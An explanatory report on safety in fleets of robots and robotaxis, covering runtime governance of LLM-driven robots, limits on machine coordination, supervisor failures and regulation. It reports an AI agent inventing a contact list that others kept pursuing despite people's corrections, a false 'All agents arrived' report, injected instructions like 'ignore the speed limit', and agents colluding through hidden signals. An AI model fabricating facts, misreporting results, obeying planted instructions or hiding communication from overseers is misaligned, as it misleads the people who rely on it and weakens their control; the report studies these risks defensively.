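Distance and reachability checks don't cover whether a robot has permission to do something. A robot might be able to pick up a fragile object without hitting anything but need a person's approval first. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, published in April 2026, Qin, Luan and colleagues propose putting permission rules in a separate program called a runtime governance layer. The language model can only request an action, and every command to the robot's motors goes through the layer.

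Each action comes with a description of the permissions it needs, its risks and how to undo it. The layer checks whether the robot may use that action in its current surroundings, then checks the details of the request. It can allow the request, refuse it, refer it to a person or change it, for example by reducing the robot's speed near people. A watcher monitors the action once it starts. If something goes wrong, the layer can pause the robot, retry the action or return the robot to a safe state. An operator can change the rules without retraining the model.

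Qin and colleagues tested the layer on one simulated robot arm with a mobile base, in 1,000 randomised trials per method and task. They compared it with direct execution and with imitations of two earlier systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which check each action only before it starts.

| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations that continued once an action had started | Successful recoveries |
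|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The full layer was no better than the simpler filters at blocking unauthorised actions. Its advantage came after an action had started, when circumstances could change. The watcher detected 61.3 per cent of violations, mostly because the researchers had fixed its chance of detecting one in each of the four simulated environments, at an average of 60 per cent. The experiment therefore shows what a watcher of that quality would achieve, but it does not show whether anyone can build one.

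The watcher detected people who came too close in only 24.8 per cent of cases. It checked for them in just one of the four environments, the one meant for spaces shared with people. The other three included one meant for real robots. Such a rule would miss a person who walks into a supposedly empty area.

Qin and colleagues leave teams of robots to future work. Permissions for individual robots wouldn't be enough, because two robots can both have permission to enter a corridor with room for only one. The layer would also need to keep track of which robot is using what, as a lock does.

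### Does a good verifier make the planner's reliability irrelevant?

If a verifier rejects every unsafe plan, an unreliable language model should not be able to cause a collision, though it can still waste time. Black-Box Simplex gives this kind of guarantee for any controller if its assumptions hold.

However, a verifier can only reject bad plans, so the model must still produce a good one. Telling it what went wrong may not be enough. In Li and colleagues' railway puzzles, GPT-6.1 Terra received images of its failed runs and removed the reported fault in 175 of 417 first revisions, but only 43 of those solved the puzzle. The other 132 failed somewhere else. Starting afresh worked just as well with the same amount of computing. The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol eventually repaired 58 of its 139 failed first answers on the hard puzzles, so the quality of the planner made a large difference.

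On a warehouse floor, the robots may have to stand still during these attempts. If each attempt takes 5.7 seconds and has an independent 25 per cent chance of passing, the robots wait about 23 seconds on average. With an 80 per cent chance, they wait about 7 seconds. If the planner never finds an acceptable plan, the robots stay safely stopped but may block others.

A verifier also checks only the hazards in its model. In Dwedar and colleagues' system, both robots depend on one camera and one vision model. If the vision model misses a person, the obstacle test leaves that person out for both robots, and a larger safety margin doesn't help. The car has no camera of its own to correct the mistake.

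Safety checks aren't designed to catch failures that create no hazard. In one of Tuzov and colleagues' tests, the operator asked for robots in a column, but the model's second plan put them side by side. The plan passed the format check, and the robots had already formed a line when the route planner failed to find a route for the group. In another run, the system reported "All agents arrived" although one of the requested robots had never moved. A revised plan had dropped that robot from the list, and the arrival check used the new list. Tuzov and colleagues recommend comparing the final assignments, destinations and results with the operator's original command, since a check against the revised plan can miss whatever the revision left out.

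## When is it safer to limit coordination?

Machines are sometimes safer when they share less, because every channel that helps them cooperate can also carry a bad map or a harmful instruction. If a language model leaves a robot out of one team's plan, the mistake spoils one job, but it can spoil ten if nine other planners build on that plan.

A well-documented example comes from software agents, not robots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file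 as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

Nobody had attacked the system. A robot fleet could make a similar mistake if one robot wrongly marked an aisle as blocked on a shared map. The other robots would avoid the aisle, so none of them would discover the error, and the lack of traffic might even seem to confirm the blockage.

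Deliberately harmful instructions can spread too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that a single compromised agent can infect a population of language-model agents exponentially fast, though these were also software agents. If each infected agent infects one more in every round of messages, about a thousand are infected after ten rounds. In a study closer to physical machines, *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that unsafe information passed between robots controlled by language models could lead to unsafe actions in all three team structures they tested. Checking where claims came from roughly halved the violations. Feng and colleagues still list the spread of poisoned maps and malicious updates through a mixed fleet as a subject for future research.

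Agents can also use a communication channel to collude without observers noticing. According to Reid and colleagues, software agents could hide signals in their choice of words or the timing of their bids, or unintentionally drift into a shorthand that people can't read. A 2025 essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, mentions reports of two AI systems that developed their own language, but also treats failure to coordinate as a danger. The nearest evidence for robots is a study in Li, Zheng and colleagues' survey, in which self-interested agents in multi-robot planning tasks learned to send manipulative messages over a shared channel. Cutting off messages wouldn't prevent all collusion, though, because pricing programs can settle on high prices just by observing each other.

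### Restricting what machines can send

The simplest way to limit coordination is to fix the message format. If a robot may report only an aisle number from 1 to 64 and whether that aisle is clear or blocked, there are 128 possible messages, and none can contain an instruction such as "ignore the speed limit". If robots could send free text, a message could include that instruction, and a language model that reads it might obey.

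Reid and colleagues rate fixed message formats among the most effective technical controls, partly because software can reject an incomplete message. In one example, an office assistant asks a booking agent in free text for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport, and the booking agent guesses the wrong one. If the request were a form, the empty field would make the agent stop and ask. They also cite a study of software agents in which miscoordination caused about one in three failures.

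A fixed format doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. One robot maker might use "blocked" for an aisle closed to forklifts and another for an aisle closed to everything. Feng and colleagues note that a message to a robot can pass every format check and still conflict with the robot's situation. For example, "Aisle 12 is clear" may be correctly formatted but 30 seconds out of date. Messages therefore need a time stamp and an expiry time, and the receiving robot still has to check the aisle with its own sensors.

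Another limit is to let machines share information but not command each other, as in Classes A and B of SAE's J3216 standard. Feng and colleagues want robots to treat the output of language models as "untrusted suggestions rather than executable commands". This stops a compromised robot from directly controlling its neighbours, but it doesn't prevent false beliefs like those caused by the empty contact file in AI Village. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with their creator and the evidence behind them. A fleet manager could label map reports the same way, and send one robot to check a reported blockage in an aisle before rerouting the others.

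Even an accurate message can do harm if every machine responds the same way. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest seller, push up its price and then switch again. When an aisle is blocked, a fleet manager can keep the robots from all crowding into the next aisle by telling only those that will soon need the blocked one, or by giving them different detours.

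Another option is to restrict only the machines that prove unreliable. Li, Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment with 24 robots that had a limited supply of digital tokens. The rules made faulty or malicious robots run out of tokens, which ended their influence on the group. This is stronger evidence for robot fleets than most of the results above because the experiment used physical robots. It also shows that a fleet can limit the spread of bad information without restricting every robot.

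### Ten robots, together or apart

Physically separating machines into groups reduces the number of pairs that can get in each other's way. Ten robots in one group form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Two separate groups of five form 10 pairs each, or 20 in total, 56 per cent fewer.

The number of meetings may not fall by as much. If each group gets half the floor, each pair in a group meets about twice as often. The table assumes that robots wander at random and that a pair's meetings depend only on the floor area and the time they spend there. It sets the single group's meetings at 45.

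| Arrangement | Possible pairs | Meetings | Robots working at once | Other robots that one robot's bad message can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of ten | 45 | 45 | 10 | 9 |
| Two groups, each with half the floor | 20 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Two groups taking turns on the whole floor | 20 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Fleet capped at seven | 21 | 21 | 7 | 6 |

Separate zones cut meetings by only 11 per cent, so in this example they do much more to contain bad messages than to prevent collisions. Time slots cut meetings by 78 per cent but leave half the robots idle. The cap removes 30 per cent of the robots and cuts meetings by more than half.

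The last column also assumes that the two groups exchange no data. If both download the same map from one server, an error in the map reaches all ten robots, even with a wall between the groups. Robots that share a floor but exchange no data can't pass on a bad map, but they can still collide.

Zones waste capacity when work arrives unevenly. If each of two zones has five robots, and seven jobs arrive in one zone and three in the other, two jobs wait while two robots stand idle. Goods that must cross the boundary also need a handover point, which is a new shared resource.

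A cap can cost very little if the floor is already crowded. Suppose a robot makes ten trips an hour when alone and loses 5 per cent of its time to each other robot on the floor. A fleet of *N* robots then makes

10*N*(1 − 0.05(*N* − 1))

trips an hour. Seven robots make 49 trips and ten make 55, but fourteen also make only 49. Cutting the fleet from fourteen to seven would therefore lose no trips and would reduce the possible pairs from 91 to 21.

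Something similar happened in the simulations of Black-Box Simplex described earlier, where robots had to cross a circle. With command blending, about 12 robots on average reached their goals in groups of 12 to 15, but only about 9 did in groups of 16. The safety proof covered every group size, so adding a sixteenth robot reduced arrivals but not safety. A cap on group size would have helped throughput there, and it could also help safety in a fleet without such a proof.

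### Staggered updates and mixed software

Feng and colleagues recommend that fleet operators install updates in stages, keep a way to restore the old version and quarantine compromised machines. Suppose a faulty update makes a robot stop about once in every 200 hours of driving. If 100 robots install it at once, the first is likely to stop within a few hours, and by then all 100 have the fault. If five robots test it for 20 hours each, only those five are at risk, but the fault has just a 39 per cent chance of appearing. For a 95 per cent chance, each of the five would have to drive for about 120 hours, or five days without a break.

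A staged update can still miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as the crowds and lost phone service in San Francisco on July 4. Two versions also share the road for a while, and Feng and colleagues include incompatible versions among the faults that an update can introduce. The staged update itself causes interference if the two versions follow conflicting rules, as happened with the language models that pulled over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. Operators therefore need to test the new version both alone and alongside the old one.

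Permanent diversity goes further by running different software on different machines, so that one fault is less likely to affect all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the programs make different mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. In AI Village, the false belief spread even though the agents came from several companies. The framework covers only agents based on language models and gives no comparable figure for robots. Robots with different software could also share an error if they relied on the same map.

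Using different software is most useful in a monitor, because a monitor that runs different software from the machines it checks is less likely to miss the same problems. It is less useful in the rules for who goes first. Machines running identical programs can deadlock when their situations are symmetrical, but machines with different priority rules can also deadlock, or both set off at once. A shared rule with a tie-break, such as giving way to the machine with the lower serial number, avoids both problems.

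### What too little communication costs

Cars can get stuck in standoffs when they can't exchange even simple messages, as was apparently the case in Austin. COSAFE, the roadside supervisor, prevented far fewer collisions when it received no data from the cars. Losing communication by accident is dangerous too. Li, Zheng and colleagues note that a split in the network can leave machines with inconsistent pictures of the world and uncoordinated actions, and Feng and colleagues point out that lost data packets alone can put machines out of step.

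Experiments on robot swarms suggest that communication can fail quite abruptly as it gets scarcer. *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a kilobot swarm* (2023) used Kilobots (small, cheap robots that pass messages to their neighbours) to imitate bees choosing a nest site. Below a critical level of communication coverage, the robots agreed poorly or not at all. Coverage depended on the robots' messaging range, density and movement. A cap on fleet size could therefore push a swarm below the critical level if its robots rely on one another to relay messages.

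However, robots sometimes do better with less communication. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) cites a study by Talamali and colleagues with the subtitle "Robot swarms adapt better to changes with constrained communication". A plausible reason is that the first robots to detect a change are in the minority, and if every robot receives messages from all the others, the majority's outdated information outweighs theirs.

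Few experiments vary both communication and the number of robots and then measure the effects on safety and speed. *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) comes close. It simulated robots that had to reach a collective decision, and the effect of a longer communication range depended on the rules they followed. In a scheme modelled on honeybees, extending the range from 0.4 to 1.2 metres reduced both the total time and the time robots spent avoiding collisions for every swarm size, apart from a slight increase in avoidance time for 150 robots at 0.8 metres. In another scheme, where robots passed on numbered versions of shared information, a longer range did not significantly improve either time with more than 20 robots, and it increased conflicts with more than 60 robots. Those conflicts were probably between versions of the data rather than between robots' paths.

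Siemensma and Haghighat (2024) tested five to ten real robots in *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots*. They found that when crowding made the robots spend more time avoiding collisions, the robots explored their surroundings less accurately. Lost messages also left the robots with differing beliefs, and one robot's decision could then push the whole swarm to a consensus, which is efficient if that robot is right.

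These swarms are weak evidence about how many robots a warehouse should run, because all of them were making a group decision rather than delivering goods, and time spent avoiding collisions is only a rough measure of danger.

### When is each side right?

As a group grows, the harm from bad messages can grow faster than the benefit of good ones. Suppose sharing map reports saves each robot five minutes a day, but each robot sends one bad report every ten years, and that report stops every robot in its group for eight hours. In a group of *N* robots, sharing saves 1,825*N* minutes a year and loses 48*N*², because a larger group both sends more bad reports and has more robots to stop.

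Ten robots should share reports, because sharing saves them 18,250 minutes and loses them 4,800. The savings and losses are equal at about 38 robots. A single group of 100 saves 182,500 minutes but loses 480,000. Splitting it into five groups of 20 cuts the loss to 96,000 minutes and hardly changes the saving, as long as most reports are useful only to robots nearby. The groups should be smaller if a bad report could injure somebody, and they can be larger if robots reliably check reports before acting on them.

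Limits on coordination make most sense for information that many machines rely on at once and can't easily check, such as a new map or a software update. The machines must also be able to operate without it for a while. A robot with good sensors and an old map may take a longer route, but it can still stop for an obstacle.

Communication is worth the risk when machines can't detect each other in time, or when they have stopped and are waiting for each other. In both cases, a short message in a fixed format is enough. It can expire within seconds, and the receiver can often check it against its own sensors. The reservations that drone companies exchange around Dallas are similarly limited.

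## What happens when the supervisor fails?

Machines may have to operate for a while without their supervisor. A supervisor can lose its connection to the machines, receive more requests than it can answer, contradict another supervisor, or make the same mistake as the machines it is checking.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, began to stop in traffic across Wuhan, in central China. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), the stoppage began at 8:57 p.m., and Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city.

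Some cars stopped on elevated roads and expressways, where getting out was dangerous. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a passenger surnamed Lu, who had spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while lorries passed on both sides. Lu's calls from the rear-seat screen kept cutting off. *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), a report on the service's return by the Chinese finance and technology outlet FintecDaily, relays an account in which an agent answered another passenger's emergency call within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away.

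Reports differ on how many cars stopped, but the best-supported number is about 100. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer's estimate of 100 or more. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days later, gives 80 to 100. ACS's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* says "hundreds", but ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) traces a similar figure to social media posts.

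*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis. Caixin Global describes the collisions as minor, which is consistent with the police statement, reported by Reuters, that passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt.

The cause is less certain. A lost connection is plausible but unconfirmed. Police made only a preliminary finding of a "system failure", which could mean a server fault, a bad software update or a lost connection. 数智研究社 states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal risk strategy that stopped them where they were. Internet Info Agency (2026) attributes a similar explanation to experts, not to the police. The customer service agent's remark about a network fault is consistent with this, but the agent may not have known the cause. City officials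 promised on April 2 to publish the results of their investigation. Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily.

If a lost data connection was the cause, the cars' own sensors and brakes were presumably still working, and driving to the next exit would have been better than stopping in an expressway lane. Stopping in the lane is reasonable when a car can no longer detect what is around it.

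Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan on April 1. Gioino (2026) reports that Beijing imposed a wider suspension a few weeks later. China was authorising robotaxis again by July 23, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). On August 3, the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) that passengers could again order cars in three Wuhan districts. FintecDaily found that customers in one district completed trips normally, while those in another could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

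### Too many questions at once

In San Francisco, the connection to Waymo's cars worked, but the remote assistants couldn't keep up with the cars' requests. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo adopted this check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

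The power cut of December 20, 2025 put out traffic signals across much of the city. In a filing to California regulators, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the regulators' definition, which requires a stop of at least two minutes with the car unable to proceed without outside help. The figure counts stops, about two per car, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, both report it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.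 Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion or a stationary vehicle in front, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that Waymo robotaxis were sometimes blocked by other Waymos, and that clearing them might require freeing particular cars first. That is hard if remote assistants treat each car as a separate case. If an assistant confirms to the third car in a queue that a signal is dark, that car still can't move until the first two do. A supervisor with a wait-for graph of the whole junction could answer the car at the front first.

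Emergency services also had to wait in a queue. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency found 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and says its records probably miss many others.

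Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called this an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. That seems right about how the cars drove, but their software also generated the requests. A rule that made a small fleet more cautious produced more requests than the staff could answer when a large fleet met hundreds of dark traffic signals.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

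Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and their colleagues developed the standard estimate in the early 2000s:

fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1,

where *N* is the neglect time, for which a machine can work alone before it needs help, and *I* is the interaction time, which a person needs to help it. While one machine works alone for *N* minutes, the person can help *N*/*I* others. The added one is the machine itself, which then gets its turn.

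Suppose a robotaxi drives for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. One assistant can then support 20 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 41 cars if the requests are evenly spaced. Real requests cluster, so some cars would wait even on an ordinary day, and a company needs more than one assistant for every 41 cars.

A power cut is worse because it shortens the neglect time of every car in the area at once. If each car now needs help after two minutes, the fan-out falls from 41 to 5. An assistant who still has 41 cars needs 20.5 minutes to help each of them once. In that time, each car drives for two minutes, gets help for half a minute and waits for 18. While it waits, it may block other cars, which then need help too.

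In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That was about one for every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. By October, the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). With the same staff, there would be one assistant for every 57 to 64 cars, but Waymo may have hired more. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress.

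These ratios alone don't show whether the staffing is adequate, because that also depends on how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven US companies refused to disclose this to a Senate investigation. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Both are good reasons to need fewer assistants on a normal day, but they are little help in estimating how many would be needed on a day when hundreds of cars have the same problem.

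The delays in San Francisco had little to do with how far away Waymo's assistants were, though critics have also objected that half of them work in the Philippines. Waymo's median one-way transmission time is 250 milliseconds from overseas and 150 from within the United States, while cars and dispatchers were waiting for minutes.

### Two supervisors with opposite instructions

Adding supervisors can lead to more contradictory instructions. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual warning on his display. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the aircraft would meet.

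Both aircraft also carried the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and calculates their distance from how long the reply takes. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to the closest approach. For example, two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. TCAS first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's units coordinate by radio so that they don't tell both crews to climb or both to descend.

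Seven seconds after the controller's instruction, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed its command. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller had given the Boeing no new instruction, so obeying him would have meant staying level. That leaves four combinations:

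| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing obeys the controller and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs** | They pass | They pass |
| **Tupolev obeys the controller and descends** | They collide | They pass |

Either supervisor alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart, but they collided because each crew obeyed a different one. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were inconsistent and partly contradictory, so both crews could believe they were acting correctly.

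In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, made clear that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller. Once a pilot reports one, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. This is sensible for the last half-minute, because TCAS updates about every second and coordinates both aircraft at once, while a controller has to speak to one crew at a time. A later version of TCAS was also better at reversing an advisory when both aircraft are moving the same way.

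Robotaxi companies have a similar rule. In their letters to the senator, they say a remote assistant gives advice and the car's own software decides whether following it is safe. (Tesla is a partial exception, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.) The rule works well when the car can detect the danger itself, such as a cyclist in the suggested path.

Letting a car reject a remote assistant's answer works less well when the car is asking because it can't tell. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car that asks whether a bus is loading children has no good basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In such cases, it would be safer to follow the more cautious of the two judgements, so that an assistant's "no" couldn't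 override the car's own suspicion. This would leave more cars stationary.

### When the supervisor makes the same mistake

A supervisor's check is worth much less if the supervisor works in a similar way to the machines it checks. A supervisor using the same prediction model as the two Waymos that hit the same towed truck would probably have approved both cars' plans.

This is a particular risk for supervisors that learn from data. If the fleet's recordings contain few oddly towed trucks, a supervisor trained on those recordings will be weak at recognizing such trucks, just as the cars are. If the fleet's own software labelled the recordings, the supervisor may also learn the software's mistakes as correct answers.

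Suppose a car's software misses one hazard in 1,000 and its supervisor misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 100,000. If the supervisor instead misses 60 per cent of the hazards that the car misses, both fail 60 times in 100,000. The supervisor's overall accuracy can be 99 per cent in both cases. Engineers therefore need to test the supervisor on situations in which the machines have failed, because a good score in ordinary traffic hardly shows whether its errors are independent of theirs.

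Writing the software separately helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test cases on each of 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in learned systems. Language models used as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

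A check that uses a different kind of evidence is more useful than a second program with the same input. A radar distance check can detect a person whom a camera model has missed. A remote assistant looking at the same camera images may miss the person too.

### Comparing the remedies

When supervisors contradict each other, a clear order of priority resolves the conflict, as it does in aviation. The other three failures need different remedies.

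| Remedy | Lost connection | Too many requests | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fallback | Helps if the machine can reach a safe place | Helps by reducing requests | No help |
| Backup links and centres | Helps unless one cause cuts them all | Helps only with spare staff | No help |
| Staged stopping | Limits the blockage | Helps if it starts early | No help |
| Monitoring by neighbours | Detects silent machines | Little help | Helps if neighbours use different sensors or software |

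Local fallback means the machine finishes a safe manoeuvre using its own sensors and computer. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without remote assistance until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora says its driverless lorries can pull off a motorway. The letters describe how the vehicles are designed to work but include no success rates. The strandings on July 4, when many people in the crowd lost phone service, suggest that finding a place to stop is harder when the streets are full.

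Fallback also reduces overload. Since the power cut, Waymo has been able to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer queries about dark signals there. In the example above, increasing the neglect time from two minutes to four would raise the fan-out from 5 to 9, which is still far too low for 41 cars.

Backup links and centres protect against the loss of a single connection or building. Waymo has four assistance centres and automatically moves work to another if one fails. Motional, another robotaxi company, has all its assistants in one centre in Las Vegas. Two links that are each down for one hour in 1,000 would both be down for one hour in a million if their failures were independent, but two phone networks may depend on the same power supply. Extra centres wouldn't have solved the problem in San Francisco unless they had idle staff.

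Staged stopping takes machines out of service gradually. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary, which reduces demand before the queue gets long. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, then told cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. The city's incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, so stopping new trips did not clear the streets quickly. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark signals, which should let it act sooner, though how much sooner is not yet public.

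After losing its connection, a fleet could similarly refuse new trips first, then leave expressways and bridges, and finally park. Each car would need to store a designated stopping place in advance. Otherwise, 100 cars might head for the same few kerbside spaces with nobody to allocate them.

Robots can also monitor their neighbours. Anders Christensen, Rehan O'Grady and Marco Dorigo tested a simple version of this in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (2009). Each robot flashed its lights regularly and adjusted its timing to match the robots around it. A robot that broke down stopped flashing, so its neighbours could identify it without a central computer. The method detected failed robots correctly and promptly, with real robots and in simulation. In simulations where working robots could repair broken ones, the group survived fairly high failure rates.

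Flashing lights show that a robot has stopped working, but not that it is using a bad map. To detect a bad map, neighbours have to compare observations. If three neighbours each judge a robot correctly 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single neighbour. Neighbours also could not have cleared the expressway in Wuhan, because a robotaxi might have detected that the one in front had stopped but could not have towed it away.

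## What does the law require of supervisors?

From January 20, 2027, European law will require that an autonomous warehouse robot be unable to operate while its remote supervision is inactive. China's draft standard for automated cars would instead require a car to deal with the situation itself when remote help fails. Each rule suits its setting reasonably well, because a robot that stops on a fenced floor endangers hardly anyone, while a car that stops on an expressway, as some did in Wuhan, may get hit from behind. The laws also differ on who must supervise, what supervisors must be able to see and do, and whether anyone is responsible when machines from different companies meet.

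### Robots in factories and warehouses

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers mobile robots, robot arms and many other machines, but not cars or aircraft. Section 3.2.4 of its Annex III requires autonomous mobile machines to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This function uses a device to send information and alerts to a remote person, who doesn't have to watch all the time and can give the machine only a few orders.

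Under this law, the supervisor is always a person, so fleet management software doesn't count as one. The information the supervisor receives must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to any current or imminent situation that is dangerous or unforeseen and needs intervention.

The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The system must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by a means such as a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine's own control system must keep performing its safety functions while it carries out a remote order, so a supervisor's mistake shouldn't cause a robot to hit someone.

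These powers are enough to end a simple deadlock. If two robots face each other in a one-lane aisle, the supervisor could move one to a passing place, assuming that counts as a safe position, and then restart the other. The supervisor couldn't use this function to send a robot on a new job across the warehouse. The limit presumably doesn't affect the routes a fleet manager assigns, which are part of normal control rather than remote surveillance, but the text is unclear on this.

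Taken literally, the visibility condition applies to stopping as well as starting. A supervisor whose camera feed fails could therefore lose the use of the remote stop when it is most useful. Designers can avoid this by making the robot stop automatically when the feed fails, which fits the rule that it must not operate without active supervision. However, one lost connection could then leave a whole fleet stopped in the aisles.

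Section 3.2.4 also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, so a surge of alerts could still overload a supervisor.

The regulation mentions encounters between machines in only a few places. A robot that drives itself to a charger must not create a risk of hitting people or other machines on the way. Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone, or detect people, animals and other obstacles, or both. Another robot counts as an obstacle. Fixed or rail-mounted lifting machines that could collide with each other must be designed so that a system to prevent collisions can be fitted. That would cover two cranes with overlapping arms, but not two forklifts that drive freely. These provisions all deal with collisions, not deadlock.

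The regulation may cover robots from one fleet more fully than this suggests. It treats several machines as one if somebody has arranged and controls them "so that they function as an integral whole". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union text, adds that manufacturers should assess how machines in a coordinated system affect one another. A company that assembles such a system for its own use takes on a manufacturer's duties. Two fleets with separate fleet managers probably don't form one whole, even if they share an aisle, so it is unclear whether any manufacturer has to assess how they affect each other. The employer's general duty to keep workers safe would still apply.

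A program that supervises robots may also fall under the regulation as a "safety component". Software can count as one if it is sold separately to perform a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and the machine could run without it. A shield sold as an add-on might well qualify.

International standards supply more of the engineering detail. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including how they detect people in their path. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and its 2025 edition gives guidance on assessing risks and reducing them with controls and stopping functions, according to *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper on robots and other physical AI systems. Manufacturers often use such standards to show that they comply with the law, but the standards are voluntary and deal mainly with injuries, not with interference such as two robots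 blocking a lift.

### Driverless cars

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in late June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Countries have to write the first of the two texts, a global technical regulation, into their own laws before it binds carmakers. The second, UN Regulation 185, would let countries recognise each other's approvals of automated vehicles. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated July 30, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it can't be in force before the end of January 2027.

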